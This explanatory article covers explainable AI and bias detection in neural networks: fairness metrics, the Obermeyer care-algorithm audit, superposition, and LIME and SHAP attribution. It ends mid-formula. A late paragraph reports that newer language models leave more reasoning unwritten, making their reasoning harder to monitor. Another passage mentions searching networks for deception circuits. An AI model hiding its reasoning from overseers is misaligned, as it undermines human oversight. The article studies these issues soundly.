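# Explainable AI and the detection of bias in deep neural networks

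## What a neural network computes and what makes it biased

Explainable AI is the branch of computer science that tries to explain why an artificial intelligence system produced a particular output. Most of the work concerns deep neural networks, the kind of model behind current image recognition, translation and chatbots. A deep network is usually a black box, meaning that people can see its inputs and outputs but cannot follow the computation in between. This makes errors hard for engineers to trace, which is more serious when the errors fall on one group of people. A hospital or a bank can use a model for years without anyone noticing that it serves one group worse than another. Even after someone notices, the cause may remain unknown. Detecting that a model treats groups differently and explaining why are separate tasks that often need different tools.

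### How a network computes and learns

A neural network turns numbers into other numbers. For a photograph, the inputs are the brightness values of the pixels; for a patient, they might be age, blood pressure and codes for past diagnoses. Between input and output sit layers, each made up of many simple units. A unit multiplies every number it receives by a weight, adds up the products, adds a constant, and puts the sum through a fixed function. A common choice of function turns negative sums into zero and leaves positive ones alone. Take a unit with inputs 2 and 1, weights 0.5 and −0.4, and a constant of 0.1. Its sum is 0.5 × 2 − 0.4 × 1 + 0.1 = 0.7, and 0.7 is its activation, which becomes an input to the next layer. Swap the two weights and the sum is −0.2, so the activation is zero. (Engineers call the constant the "bias" of the unit. It has nothing to do with unfairness.)

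"Deep" just means that there are many layers. A large network can have billions of weights, and nobody chooses them by hand. Engineers start from random values and run the network on labelled examples, which are inputs paired with the answer the network ought to give. A formula called the loss measures how far the output lies from the label. The gradient is then a list of slopes, one for each weight, giving how fast the loss would rise if that weight went up a little. Each weight moves a small step against its slope:

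new weight = old weight − step size × slope

Repeat this over enough examples and the outputs come to match the labels fairly well, often on new cases too.

Training does not take into account what the label is supposed to mean. If the label records who received treatment, the network learns to predict who receives treatment, even if the hospital wanted to know who needs it. The network can also learn to use any pattern in the inputs that lowers the loss, whether or not a doctor would think it relevant.

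The phrase "white box" has two meanings that are easy to confuse. A white-box model is simple enough in structure that a person can see how it decides, such as a points score that adds two for age over 65 and three for an earlier stroke. White-box access is permission to inspect a model's weights and internal activity. Anyone who downloads an open-weight language model has white-box access to billions of numbers but still cannot tell from them how the model decides. A lender's ten-line scoring rule may be easy to read, yet outsiders have no white-box access to it if it is a trade secret.

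### Three things called bias

In medicine, "bias" usually refers to unequal results. *Evaluating Algorithmic Bias in 30-Day Hospital Readmission Models* defines algorithmic bias as differences in results or performance between subgroups that may lead to differences in allocation or outcomes. Detecting it requires an outcome audit, which compares a model's results across groups without looking inside the model. The auditor needs the model's outputs, each person's group, and ideally a record of what later happened to them.

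People also call a model biased when it relies on a protected attribute, such as race or sex, or on a proxy, which is another input that carries information about that attribute. This kind of bias concerns how the model computes its output, so a model can have it even when its results are equal across groups.

Models can also learn shortcuts, which are patterns that predict the answer in the training data but have no real bearing on the task. *A bias evaluation checklist for predictive models and its pilot application* describes a stroke model in which colon cancer screening, sinusitis and accidental injury were significant predictors, though none of them is relevant to strokes. All three are signs that a person sees doctors often, so the model may work worse for people who don't. Image classifiers learn shortcuts too.

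The three can occur separately. A shortcut may degrade everyone's results equally, and a model may use sex as an input without harming anyone. A model can also be less accurate for a small group because the training data held few examples from that group, with no proxy or shortcut involved.

### Measuring unequal results

Auditors have many formulas to choose from. Three of them come up constantly:

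- **Demographic parity:** the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- **Equalized odds:** among people with the same true outcome, the model gives a positive prediction to the same share of each group.
- **Calibration:** among people with the same score, the outcome turns out equally common in each group.

Here are invented counts for a model that flags patients for extra help.

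| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients | 100 | 100 |
| Patients who need help | 50 | 20 |
| Flagged, among those who need help | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 20 (80%) |
| Flagged, among those who do not | 10 of 50 (20%) | 16 of 80 (20%) |
| Flagged in all | 50 (50%) | 32 (32%) |
| Need help, among those flagged | 40 of 50 (80%) | 16 of 32 (50%) |

The model satisfies equalized odds exactly. It fails demographic parity because it flags half of group A and under a third of group B. It also fails calibration because a flagged person has an 80% chance of being in need in one group and a 50% chance in the other.

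A better model may still be unable to equalize both its error rates and the share of flagged patients who need help. If a share *p* of a group needs help, and the model flags a share *t* of those patients and a share *f* of the rest, then the share of flagged patients who need help is *tp* / (*tp* + *f*(1 − *p*)). Equalized odds requires *t* and *f* to be the same in every group, so if *p* differs between groups, this share differs too, unless the model never raises a false alarm. The auditor therefore has to choose which kind of equality matters for the decision at hand.

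*Introduction and Algorithmic Fairness (Part 2)*, a university course reader by Stoyanovich and Wood, reprints a 2020 *Nature* article in which Matt Kusner and Joshua Loftus discuss the weaknesses of several such criteria. The US has a looser legal version of demographic parity for hiring, the 80% rule, under which no group's acceptance rate should fall below 80% of the highest group's. The invented model would fail that too, at 64%. But parity makes little sense where the true rates differ for good reason; Kusner and Loftus give the example of arrests for violent crime, which men commit more often. Criteria that condition on the true outcome have a different weakness, which is that they take the recorded outcome as given. A lender can give the same treatment to everyone who repays, yet discrimination by employers may have made it harder for some people to repay.

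### Where the definitions come under strain

Deleting race from the data rarely removes racial bias. A person's address often predicts race quite well, so a model with no race input can still sort people by race. Deleting the proxies as well soon leaves almost nothing to work with. Kusner and Loftus point out that in parole decisions, even the number of previous offences can reflect biased policing, which leaves a choice between removing nearly all the data and keeping biased data.

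Conversely, a model of breast cancer risk should use sex, because the disease is far more common in women. Such a model explicitly uses a protected attribute and fails demographic parity by a wide margin. Without sex as an input, though, it would be less accurate, overstating the risk for men and understating it for women.

Using race in medical formulas has proved much harder to defend. The standard estimate of kidney function long included an adjustment implying that Black people have healthier kidneys than otherwise similar White people. According to *Awareness of Racial and Ethnic Bias and Potential Solutions to Address Bias*, this could restrict Black patients' care, including their access to transplants. *The Movement to Remove Race From Clinical Decision-Making Tools* (2026), a brief from the American health policy research organisation KFF, describes a growing number of medical specialties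 and institutions moving away from race-based tools. The kidney formula differs from the breast cancer model in whether the attribute itself affects the disease or only stands in for something else. *Promoting Equity In Clinical Decision Making* recommends assessing every variable for its place on the causal pathway to the outcome. Many causal explanations can fit the same data, so deciding between them has to rely partly on experiments and knowledge of the field.

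One simple test for bias is to change a single attribute, such as race, and keep the rest of the input the same. SmarterArticles' *Medical AI Passed the Audit* (2026) reports a test of this kind by Xiaoyang Wang, Tianrui Wang and Christopher Yang on teams of language models doing emergency triage. The researchers built 20 teams by combining five models with four ways of arranging their conversation. They gave each team the case of a 47-year-old man with chest pain twice, once with the word "Black" added. In 57 of 60 runs, the teams rated the case as more urgent with the added word, and in the other three the rating did not change. The test exposes a reliance on race that accuracy and group-average checks on the individual models can miss, but it does not show which rating was medically right. It may also understate the problem, since a single word captures only a little of how race affects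 a person's life.

### The care-management algorithm

*Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues, 2019) is the best-known outcome audit in medicine. It examines a commercial tool that US health systems use to choose patients for "high-risk care management", a programme that gives people with complex needs extra nurses and appointments. Tools like it score roughly 200 million people a year, by industry estimates. The study is relevant here whether or not the tool is a neural network, because the tool's makers trained it to predict a label.

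At the hospital in the study, the software automatically identified patients for the programme if their risk was above the 97th percentile. For those above the 55th percentile, it gave a doctor information about the patient, and the doctor considered whether to enrol them. The team compared 6,079 Black patients with 43,539 White patients, using scores from 2013 to 2015 alongside diagnoses, laboratory results and insurance claims.

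Black patients were sicker than White patients with the same score. At the 97th percentile, they had 4.8 chronic conditions on average, compared with 3.8 for White patients. They also had worse diabetes, blood pressure, kidney function and anaemia across the range of scores. To estimate the effect, the team simulated a correction, replacing healthier White patients just above the cut-off with sicker Black patients just below it until the patients at the margin were equally ill. This raised the Black share of automatically identified patients from 17.7% to 46.5%.

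The tool used age, sex, insurance type, diagnoses, procedures, medications and past costs, but not race. The bias came from the label, which was the patient's total medical spending in the following year. Judged on that label, the tool was close to fair, since at the median score Black patients cost 5,147 dollars and White patients 4,995. But at the same number of chronic illnesses, Black patients cost 1,801 dollars a year less on average. Obermeyer and colleagues suggest several reasons, including barriers to care even for insured patients, lower trust in the health system, and doctors' perceptions of Black patients. Because of this gap, a model that predicts cost accurately must underestimate how ill Black patients are. *Assessing risk, automating racism*, a commentary in the same issue of *Science*, stressed how benign the choice of label had seemed.

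The team then tested this diagnosis by training three new models that differed only in their label, all without race as an input. Black patients made up 14.1% of the top 3% by predicted risk when the label was total cost, 21.0% when it was avoidable costs (emergency visits and hospital stays), and 26.7% when it was active chronic conditions. These figures are a better guide to what a different model would achieve than the 46.5% from the simulated swap. That figure is much higher presumably in part because the swap used how ill patients actually turned out to be, which no model has in advance. The loss in accuracy was modest. The highest-risk group under the chronic-conditions model accounted for 12.1% of all costs, compared with 16.5% under the cost model.

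A list of the tool's most influential inputs would probably have included past costs, diagnoses and medications, all sensible predictors of next year's spending, but not race. A suspicious reader might have wondered about the costs. But the list could not have shown that equally sick patients cost different amounts, because that is a fact about American health care, not part of the model's arithmetic. Finding the bias required health records to compare with the scores, and knowledge of what the makers had trained the tool to predict. White-box access to the weights would have provided neither. An outcome audit would also have missed the bias if it had compared the scores only with spending.

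Human oversight did little to help. Of the patients the programme enrolled, 19.2% were Black, barely more than the 18.3% expected if it had chosen randomly among patients with similar scores. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have raised the share to 26.9%.

After the team contacted the manufacturer, the manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million patients and confirmed the result. At equal scores, Black patients in that dataset had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients. A new label combining predicted health with predicted cost cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758, with the inputs and training process unchanged.

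In Senate testimony, Obermeyer (2024) described the problem as wider than one product, involving a family of poorly designed algorithms built and used in both the public and private sectors. Obermeyer discussed the subject again in KFF's podcast episode *Is AI (Still) Biased?* (2026), which covers AI bias in patient management and the health care industry's progress since the 2019 study.

There is still no agreement on who should catch the next such label. Agyei (2026), in *Beyond the algorithm*, cites the cost-based tool as one of several cases showing how unclear responsibility for monitoring and correcting clinical AI can be. Runquist (2026), in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care*, assigns that responsibility to the executives who buy the tools, at a time when federal requirements are narrowing. Runquist also notes that evidence on groups other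 than Black patients is much more limited.

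## Why single decisions of a deep network are hard to explain

The bias in the care-management tool had a short explanation because it came from the choice of label. Other biases come from how a network learned to use its inputs. Explaining one of those requires saying why the network gave a particular patient or applicant a particular output, and even the engineers who built a deep network usually can't do that.

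### Kinds of opacity

A system is opaque when people cannot know how it reached an output. Jenna Burrell, in *How the Machine "Thinks"* (2016), distinguishes three reasons for opacity. The first is that a company or a government keeps the workings secret. The second is that most people lack the expertise to read code. The third comes from machine learning itself, because the models are very large and the structure they learn does not follow the steps of human reasoning.

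A court can order a company to disclose its scoring rule, and a claimant who cannot read the rule can hire someone who can. Neither step helps much with a deep network, because its weights are unreadable even to an expert who has access to them.

Opacity also depends on who is looking at the model. In *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)*, Afroogh, Ahmed and colleagues (2026) distinguish models whose computation even their developers cannot follow, models whose scientific basis experts in the field do not know, and models that make no intuitive sense to ordinary users. A short statistical formula for heart risk may be clear to its developer and to a cardiologist but not to the patient.

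### What it would take to follow a model

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, replaced the vague word "transparent" with narrower properties that people can check. One is simulatability, which means that a person can take the input and the model's parameters and work through every calculation to the output in a reasonable time. A points score easily meets this standard, but someone doing one multiplication a second without sleep would need almost 32 years to work out a single output of a network with a billion weights.

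Decision trees sort cases through a series of yes-or-no questions. A tree may have thousands of branches while any one patient passes through only a dozen questions, so a doctor could follow each decision without being able to keep the whole model in mind. Lipton therefore suggests two versions of simulatability, one based on the size of the model and one on the calculation needed for a single output.

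A model is decomposable if each input, parameter and calculation has an intuitive meaning of its own. A weight between two units deep inside a network usually has no such meaning, unlike a branch of a decision tree that holds all patients with diastolic blood pressure over 150. Simple models can also lack this property. Lipton gives the example of a linear model of flu risk, in which the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age, infancy or immune deficiency, so anyone who reads that weight in isolation could conclude that the vaccine causes flu.

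The type of a model does not determine whether people can understand it. Lipton argues that a very deep tree or an unwieldy list of rules could be less transparent than a compact neural network. Researchers still use Lipton's definitions of transparency. For example, *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026) sorts models by them and limits the depth of its standard decision trees to keep them simulatable, meaning simple enough for a person to work through.

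### Where the difficulty comes from

In an ordinary program, a rule such as "refuse if income is below 20,000" is a line of code, and an investigator can find it and ask the programmer why it is there. A trained network has no such line. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of mechanistic interpretability, the study of networks' internal computations, observes that people specify "how models learn, but not what they learn".

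The inputs also interact. Suppose a unit adds two yes-or-no inputs, subtracts 1, and turns negative results into zero. The inputs record whether a patient takes drug A and drug B, which are dangerous only in combination. The unit's activation is 1 if the patient takes both and 0 otherwise. Removing either drug reduces the activation from 1 to 0, so each drug seems to account for all of it. Linear models don't have this problem, because each input adds its own amount whatever the others are. In a deep network, units like this one feed into further layers of units, and the effect of one input can depend on all the rest. With just 40 yes-or-no inputs there are over a trillion combinations. A network could rely on a patient's sex only for patients above a certain age with a certain diagnosis, and the average effect of sex over all patients might look negligible.

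Artificial networks often spread a concept over many units instead of giving each concept its own unit, which would be simpler. This arrangement is known as distributed representation, and Geoffrey Hinton was already studying it in 1986. Neuroscientists used to joke about a "grandmother cell", a neuron that fires only at the sight of one's grandmother. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (Ivanitskiy, Jasper and colleagues, 2026) notes that the experiments behind the so-called Jennifer Aniston neuron found a neuron that also responded to Lisa Kudrow, Aniston's co-star in *Friends*.

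Some networks store each word as a list of numbers. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) cites a famous result in which subtracting the numbers for "man" from those for "king" and adding those for "woman" gives roughly the list for "queen". Gender here corresponds to a direction, meaning a fixed pattern of change across many numbers. An investigator who checked the numbers one at a time could easily miss it.

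One concept can involve many units, or neurons. Researchers call a unit polysemantic if it responds to many concepts. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that may fire for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names. The best-known explanation is superposition, the idea that a network stores more features (properties of the input that it registers) than it has neurons by giving each feature its own direction.

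### Three features in two neurons

The smallest interesting case has three features and two neurons. Ivanitskiy and colleagues illustrate it with colours, using neurons that can have negative activations. Red is the direction (1, 0), green is (−1/2, √3/2) and blue is (−1/2, −√3/2), so the three directions are 120 degrees apart. If several colours are present, their activations add up.

| Colours present | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
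|---|---|---|
| Red | 1 | 0 |
| Green | −0.5 | 0.87 |
| Blue | −0.5 | −0.87 |
| Red and green | 0.5 | 0.87 |
| Red, green and blue | 0 | 0 |

Neuron 1 reacts to all three colours, and a reading of −0.5 could mean green or blue. Neuron 2 reacts to green and blue in opposite ways. Neither neuron stands for a single colour, but the next layer can still recover all three. To measure red, it multiplies each activation by the matching number in red's direction and adds the results. The total is 1 if only red is present and −0.5 if only green is present. The usual kind of unit sets negative values to zero, so the −0.5 becomes zero. The same calculation works for green and blue.

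The drawback is that the colours interfere with each other. When red and green are both present at full strength, each measures only 0.5. Some mixtures also become indistinguishable. For example, red at one-third strength produces activations of (1/3, 0), and so does full-strength red with green and blue at two-thirds each. If no more than two colours ever occur together, each pair of activations corresponds to exactly one mixture. The scheme therefore suits sparse features, which are absent from most inputs.

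Elhage and colleagues showed that small networks learn such arrangements in training. They gave networks five artificial features to store in two dimensions. When the features were present most of the time, the network stored only the two most important. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, and at 90% it stored all five, as a pentagon. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks. If it does, rare features are the natural candidates for sharing neurons, as *From Approximation to Emergence* points out. That would be a problem for anyone looking for bias, because a feature that matters only for a small group of patients is rare almost by definition.

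Some researchers dispute superposition. Barez and colleagues call it a hypothesis rather than an established fact, and note that neurons can become polysemantic even when a network has enough of them. Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* and argues that researchers misread the classic evidence. Much of it came from InceptionV1, an early image network in which one neuron responded both to cat faces and to the fronts of cars. Cammarata attributes this evidence to flaws in the network's architecture and weak tools for studying it. Almost none of the neurons in Inception's last layer were easy to interpret when it was first studied, but 99–100% are after ordinary improvements to the architecture, with no change in size or training data. Cammarata calls the essay a working hypothesis, but Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning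 to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, also report that neurons in language models rarely contribute two unrelated concepts at once.

If they are right, large networks are considerably more decomposable than most researchers believed, and there is less need for tools such as sparse autoencoders, which are second networks trained to separate mixed features. The networks would still not be simulatable. A person could look up what any neuron does, but to explain one decision, they would have to describe how a great many neurons combined to produce it.

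### The argument that every graspable explanation is partial

There is a more general argument for opacity, which does not depend on how networks store features:

1. An explanation of a decision must be faithful, which means that it matches what the model actually computes.
2. It must be short enough for a person to grasp.
3. A short account of a complex function leaves something out.
4. So every graspable explanation of a complex model is partial.

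The first premise is hard to give up when the aim is to find bias. An explanation that cited an acceptable factor when the model had relied on race would let a model pass when it ought to fail. Lipton describes a system in which one model chooses actions in a game and a second explains them. Its developers trained the second model to imitate what human players had said, so its explanations may sound plausible without accurately describing how the first model chose.

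Many explanation methods build a simpler stand-in for the black box. Afroogh and colleagues argue that if the stand-in were completely faithful, the original would no longer be a black box and would need no explanation. They conclude that every stand-in is either unfaithful or of unknown faithfulness. This does not seem to follow, because an explanation can be faithful without being complete. "This applicant would have been accepted with 2,000 dollars more income" may be exactly true of a model and reveal almost nothing else about it. Their argument rules out only a perfect copy that is also easy to read.

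How short an explanation has to be depends on the reader. A patient may want three sentences, whereas a regulator might have a team, software and six months to study a longer one. Lipton concedes that a "reasonable" time is subjective, but points out that the limits of human capacity restrict how much this matters. Even a team that can check a million steps, rather than the hundred one person might manage, falls far short of the billions a deep network may take.

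The third premise depends on what counts as complex, since a network with many weights may compute something simple. But even a network trained on a simple task can be hard to explain. Researchers have trained networks on group operations, which are rules for combining two elements, such as adding hours on a clock. The task has a short mathematical description, but the method each network learned was hard to work out. According to Barez and colleagues, one team published an explanation in 2023, another argued in 2024 that it was incomplete and offered a different one, and a third showed in 2025 that both were incomplete.

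Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025) prove a version of the premise for complex functions in *When Are Local Post-hoc Explanations Informative?* They represent what a person already knows about a model as a set of functions that it might be. Learning the model's output for one case rules out some of these functions, and learning the explanation may rule out more. They call the explanation informative if the remaining functions allow fewer patterns of predictions on a random sample of other cases. Loosely speaking, you can learn something from an informative explanation of your loan decision about what the model might do to other people.

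Several popular methods fail this test when the model could be arbitrarily complex. One method gives the slope of the output with respect to each input. Suppose it shows that, at your income, more income raises the score. If nothing limits how sharply the function can bend, the score could start falling one dollar higher, so you can't infer anything certain about anyone else from the slope. Günther and colleagues prove similar results for three other kinds of explanation, and show that no finite number of explanations solves the problem. The methods become informative once the function is known to be simple, for instance because its slopes and curvature are limited or because it is a tree with few levels.

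These proofs cover tabular data, such as loan applications and patient records, and concern what someone can conclude with certainty. A trained network is probably much better behaved than the worst possible function. But lenders rarely guarantee this when they send out an explanation, and without a guarantee the applicant cannot tell whether it is true of the lender's network.

So the argument mostly holds for large networks. Barez and colleagues call the translation of a network into a human-readable causal account "inherently lossy". They add that the loss is hard to estimate, since nobody understands the original network well enough to compare the two.

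### When a partial explanation is enough

People rarely need a complete explanation, though. An applicant may only want to know whether the decision would have been different if the form had said "male". Someone with access to the model can answer that faithfully by running it on both versions of the form, without understanding the network. A doctor may only want to know whether an image model relied on the tumour or on the text in the corner of the scan.

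The weakness of a partial account is that somebody has to think of the right question. It can show that a model relies on something, but it is much worse at showing that the model does not. Barez and colleagues therefore recommend that researchers limit their claims to what they searched. For example, researchers looking for a deception circuit, a set of network parts that jointly produce deception, should report that they found none among the top 10% of components by influence, rather than that none exists. Similarly, an auditor who finds no sign of race among a model's ten most influential inputs has not shown that the model ignores race.

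Another objection is that a complex model can make simple decisions. For example, a single patient's path through the tree with thousands of branches may be short. Networks built from units that turn negative sums into zero are similar. If an input to such a unit has a weight of 0.5, raising that input by 0.1 raises the activation by exactly 0.05, as long as the unit's sum stays positive. A whole network of these units behaves the same way until some unit's sum crosses zero. So around almost any input, there is a region where a list of slopes describes exactly how the network's output changes.

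The region in which an explanation holds may be tiny. A network with millions of units has millions of points at which its behaviour can change, and a small change in the input may cross several. Lipton warns that a heatmap of the pixels that most influenced an output can look very different after a change to a single pixel. An explanation would be more useful if it included the range in which it holds, for example "this holds for any income within 5,000 dollars of yours". Günther and colleagues similarly suggest accompanying explanations with information about how stable the model or the explanation is. They see instability as less of a problem when engineers use explanations to explore data or find bugs than in legal and safety-critical settings, where recipients expect to be able to rely on them.

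### The comparison with people

Demanding this kind of explanation may hold models to a standard that people don't meet. Nobody can list the computations in a doctor's brain, and Lipton notes that humans have none of the forms of transparency discussed above. People do give reasons for their decisions, but the process that produces the reasons may be separate from the one that produces the decision. Lipton cites work by journalists and social scientists on university admissions, where talk of an applicant's "leadership" or "originality" has often disguised racial or gender discrimination. Insisting on transparency can also mean turning down a more accurate model, and Lipton cautions that the demand for transparency may sometimes be a concession to institutional prejudice against new methods. The computer scientist Cynthia Rudin, by contrast, opposes any use of black-box models in high-stakes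 decisions.

The usual reply is that a prejudiced doctor harms only that doctor's patients, while a model such as the care-management algorithm repeats the same error across millions of cases. Lipton also warns against reproducing bad human habits "at scale". This is a good reply, but human errors are sometimes less varied than it implies, because thousands of doctors can share a prejudice.

Uniformity also makes a model easier to test and repair. An auditor can run the same case through it a thousand times with one detail changed, which would be impractical with an admissions officer. Replacing the label the care tool was trained to predict removed most of its measured bias. The comparison with people is a fair objection to demanding a complete explanation of every output, but it doesn't justify less rigorous testing, where models can meet a higher standard than people can.

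### What researchers expect

Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, says of large language models on its *Transformer Circuits Thread* that "nobody really knows how they work internally". Its interpretability team long aimed to change that by breaking networks into understandable components. In *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026), Lindsey reported that the team had shifted towards work likely to help AI safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. A year earlier, Google DeepMind's interpretability team had made a similar move away from what *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels et al., 2025) calls ambitious reverse-engineering.

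Neither change of plan proves that full understanding is impossible. Barez and colleagues describe the obstacles as open challenges rather than fundamental barriers, but they advise treating even a carefully verified account of a network as the best explanation so far. Afroogh and colleagues are more pessimistic about explaining black boxes to the people who use them. They would rather have qualified experts check a system's outputs against established knowledge and real results, which requires no claim about what happens inside the system.

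Language models can also write out their reasoning, but Lindsey's update gives reasons to be cautious about treating it as an explanation of their decisions. Claude Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra is harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol. When a model leaves more of its computation unwritten, someone reading its written reasoning is less likely to find what decided the answer.

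## Attributing a decision to its inputs

The most common partial explanation of a network's decision is a feature attribution, a set of scores for how much each input contributed to one output. For a refused loan, it might be a list such as "income −12, postcode −7, age +3". For an image, it is usually a saliency map, a heatmap drawn over the pixels. These explanations are post hoc, meaning a separate procedure produces them after training without changing the model. Most methods compare the real input with other inputs, and much of the argument about them is over which other inputs to use.

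### LIME

Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016), in *Why Should I Trust You?*, introduced LIME, short for "local interpretable model-agnostic explanations". It only requires the ability to run the model, so an auditor can use it without white-box access. To explain why a classifier labelled a photograph "Labrador", the software does the following:

1. It divides the photograph into patches of similar neighbouring pixels.
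2. It makes many copies, each with a random selection of patches greyed out.
3. It runs the classifier on every copy and records the probability of "Labrador".
4. It weights each copy by its closeness to the original, so a copy with two patches missing counts for more than one with forty missing.
5. It fits a linear model that predicts the recorded probabilities from which patches are present, using only a few patches (ten, say).

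The software fits a linear model *g* by minimising the sum of π(*z*) × (*f*(*z*) − *g*(*z*))² over all the copies *z*, where *f* is the classifier and π(*z*) is the closeness weight. The linear model's weights are the explanation. For text, the software removes words instead of patches.

Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME on models simple enough for the right answer to be known. They trained classifiers of product reviews that used at most ten words for any one review, and LIME found more than 90% of those words on average. They also described cases where LIME must fail. No patch is responsible when a model labels sepia photographs "retro", and no linear model will fit well if the original model's output is highly nonlinear even close to the input. Ribeiro and colleagues suggest measuring how well the linear model fits the copies and reporting this to the user.

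### Shapley values and SHAP

In 1953, Lloyd Shapley proposed a way to divide the winnings of a game among players who had cooperated. Imagine the players joining one at a time, and credit each with the change in winnings when they join. This depends on the order, so average over all possible orders. Applied to a model, the inputs are the players and the output is the winnings. With *n* inputs, the Shapley value of input *i* is

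φᵢ = Σ [ |S|! × (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The sum runs over every set S of inputs that does not contain *i*. |S| is the number of inputs in the set, and v(S) is the output when only those inputs are known. The first bracket is the fraction of all orderings of the inputs in which exactly the members of S come before *i*.

The unit from the previous section has an activation of 1 only if a patient takes both drug A and drug B. If A is added first, it contributes 0 and B then contributes 1. In the other order, the contributions are reversed. Averaging over the two orders gives each drug one half, and these shares add up to the activation.

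Lundberg and Lee (2017), who introduced SHAP in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*, proved that Shapley values are the only additive attributions with three properties. The shares add up to the output, an absent input gets nothing, and an input's share never falls when the model changes so that the input contributes at least as much as before in every combination of inputs. LIME with its usual settings lacks at least one of these properties.

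The term v(S) is difficult to evaluate because most models cannot run with some inputs missing. SHAP fills each gap with many possible values and averages the outputs. Lundberg and Lee defined this as an average over cases that share the known inputs, but often simplified the computation by drawing the missing values as if they were independent of the known ones. When inputs are correlated, the two averages can differ widely.

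### A postcode that matches race

Suppose a lender's risk score is 10 when the postcode, P, is 1 and 0 when P is 0. The form also records race, R, but the score doesn't depend on it. The town is completely segregated, so R always equals P. Each value has probability one half, so the average score is 5. An applicant with P = R = 1 scores 10, which leaves 5 points above the average to divide between postcode and race.

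| Inputs known | Average score, correlation broken | Average score, correlation respected |
|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 5 |
| Postcode only | 10 | 10 |
| Race only | 5 | 10 |
| Both | 10 | 10 |

The software can break the correlation by filling in a missing postcode from the whole town. Race then adds nothing whether it joins first or second, so postcode gets 5 and race gets 0. The software can instead preserve the correlation by filling in the postcode from applicants of the same race, who all have P = 1. Whichever input joins first then raises the average from 5 to 10 and the other adds nothing, so each gets 2.5.

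In *Feature relevance quantification in explainable AI*, Janzing, Minorics and Blöbaum (2019) argue for breaking the correlation, using a smaller version of the same calculation without the labels. They want to explain how a program's inputs affect its output. The link between race and postcode in the town is outside the program, so they consider it a mistake to credit an input that the formula never uses.

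Suppose the lender refuses everyone who scores 10. Changing R on the form and leaving P alone never changes the decision, so the 0 for race is good evidence against direct discrimination, which means treating people worse because of race itself. But the 0 is badly misleading about indirect discrimination, which the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarises as a seemingly neutral criterion leading to less favourable treatment of a protected group. The lender could truthfully report that race contributed nothing to the score, even though it refuses every applicant of one race and none of the other.

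The 2.5 for race is a warning of that problem, but it does not measure discrimination, and the lender could truthfully reply that the score never uses race. Race would get the same 2.5 if the postcode were there for a good reason, such as flood risk in home insurance. Neither calculation shows whether the lender had such a reason or chose the postcode because it tracks race, and a court would probably want to know both.

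Chen, Janizek and colleagues (2020), in *True to the Model or True to the Data?*, defend SHAP by arguing that the right version depends on what it is used for. They trained a model to predict defaults on loans from the lender LendingClub, then simulated applicants changing up to ten of their details to the average, starting with those that SHAP ranked highest. The predicted risk fell much faster when the ranking came from the version that breaks correlations, because that version gives no credit to details the model does not use. In a second experiment, they simulated a drug response that depended on 40 of 1,000 genes. Here the version that respects correlations found more of the 40, because it also credited relevant genes that the model had not used, relying instead on correlated ones. They add that this version can reveal when a model depends indirectly on a sensitive attribute that its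 developers left out, although a plain check of correlations can do that too.

Both versions have drawbacks. Breaking the correlation means scoring applicants with R = 1 and P = 0, who do not exist in this town. This is harmless for a one-line rule, but a network has learned little about such cases, and its outputs for them may be arbitrary. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) gives this as the reason Aas, Jullum and Løland, writing about risk management, preferred to respect the correlation, unlike Janzing and colleagues. Respecting the correlation makes the shares depend on which inputs the auditor lists. Postcode gets 5 if it is the only input listed, 2.5 if race is also listed, and 1.67 if a third input matches them both, even though the score doesn't change. Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020), in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance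 measures*, call the choice a catch-22 and point out that two fairness audits of one model could reach different results for this reason.

A third option is to add assumptions about causes. *Causal Shapley Values* (2020) separates an input's direct effect from its indirect effect through other inputs. If race determines where people in the town can live, race gets 2.5, all of it indirect. If some other factor produced both race and where people live, race gets 0. Another variant, which Kumar and colleagues discuss, counts only the orders in which causes join before their effects, and would give race the full 5. The choice also affects real audits. *Rational Shapley Values* (2021) uses data from Broward County, Florida, on COMPAS, a tool for predicting whether defendants will reoffend. Race gets a larger share there with a causal version than with one that detects only direct effects.

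It helps to combine attribution with an outcome audit. *Explaining quantitative measures of fairness*, in the SHAP documentation, describes using SHAP values to explain a fairness measure such as demographic parity. With the correlation broken, postcode gets +5 for every applicant with R = 1 and −5 for every applicant with R = 0. The two groups' average scores differ by 10, and the whole gap comes through postcode. This finding is much more useful than "race: 0", but the auditor needs to know each applicant's race to obtain it.

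Lawyers have been wary of relying on attributions alone. Vale, El-Sharif and Ali (2022), in *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) post-hoc explainability methods*, compared post hoc explanations with the definitions in European Union non-discrimination law and found the explanations useful in many cases but unfit to be the sole guarantee of fair outcomes. Babic and Cohen (2023), in the *Minnesota Law Review*, call the prevailing methods "insincere-by-design" because they supply reasons after the fact. That criticism fits LIME, which describes a second model, better than SHAP, which averages the real model's outputs. Kumar and colleagues raise the more serious problem that explanations can be manipulated to hide a model's discrimination.

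### Integrated gradients and Grad-CAM

Engineers with white-box access can also use gradients, the slopes of the output with respect to the inputs. Gradients alone make poor attributions. Suppose an output rises from 0 to 1 as its only input goes from 0 to 1, and then stays flat. At an input of 2 the gradient is zero, so the input gets no credit even though the output depends on nothing else.

Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, solved this by collecting slopes along a path. Their method, integrated gradients, starts from a baseline such as an all-black image and moves in a straight line to the real input. The share of input *i* is

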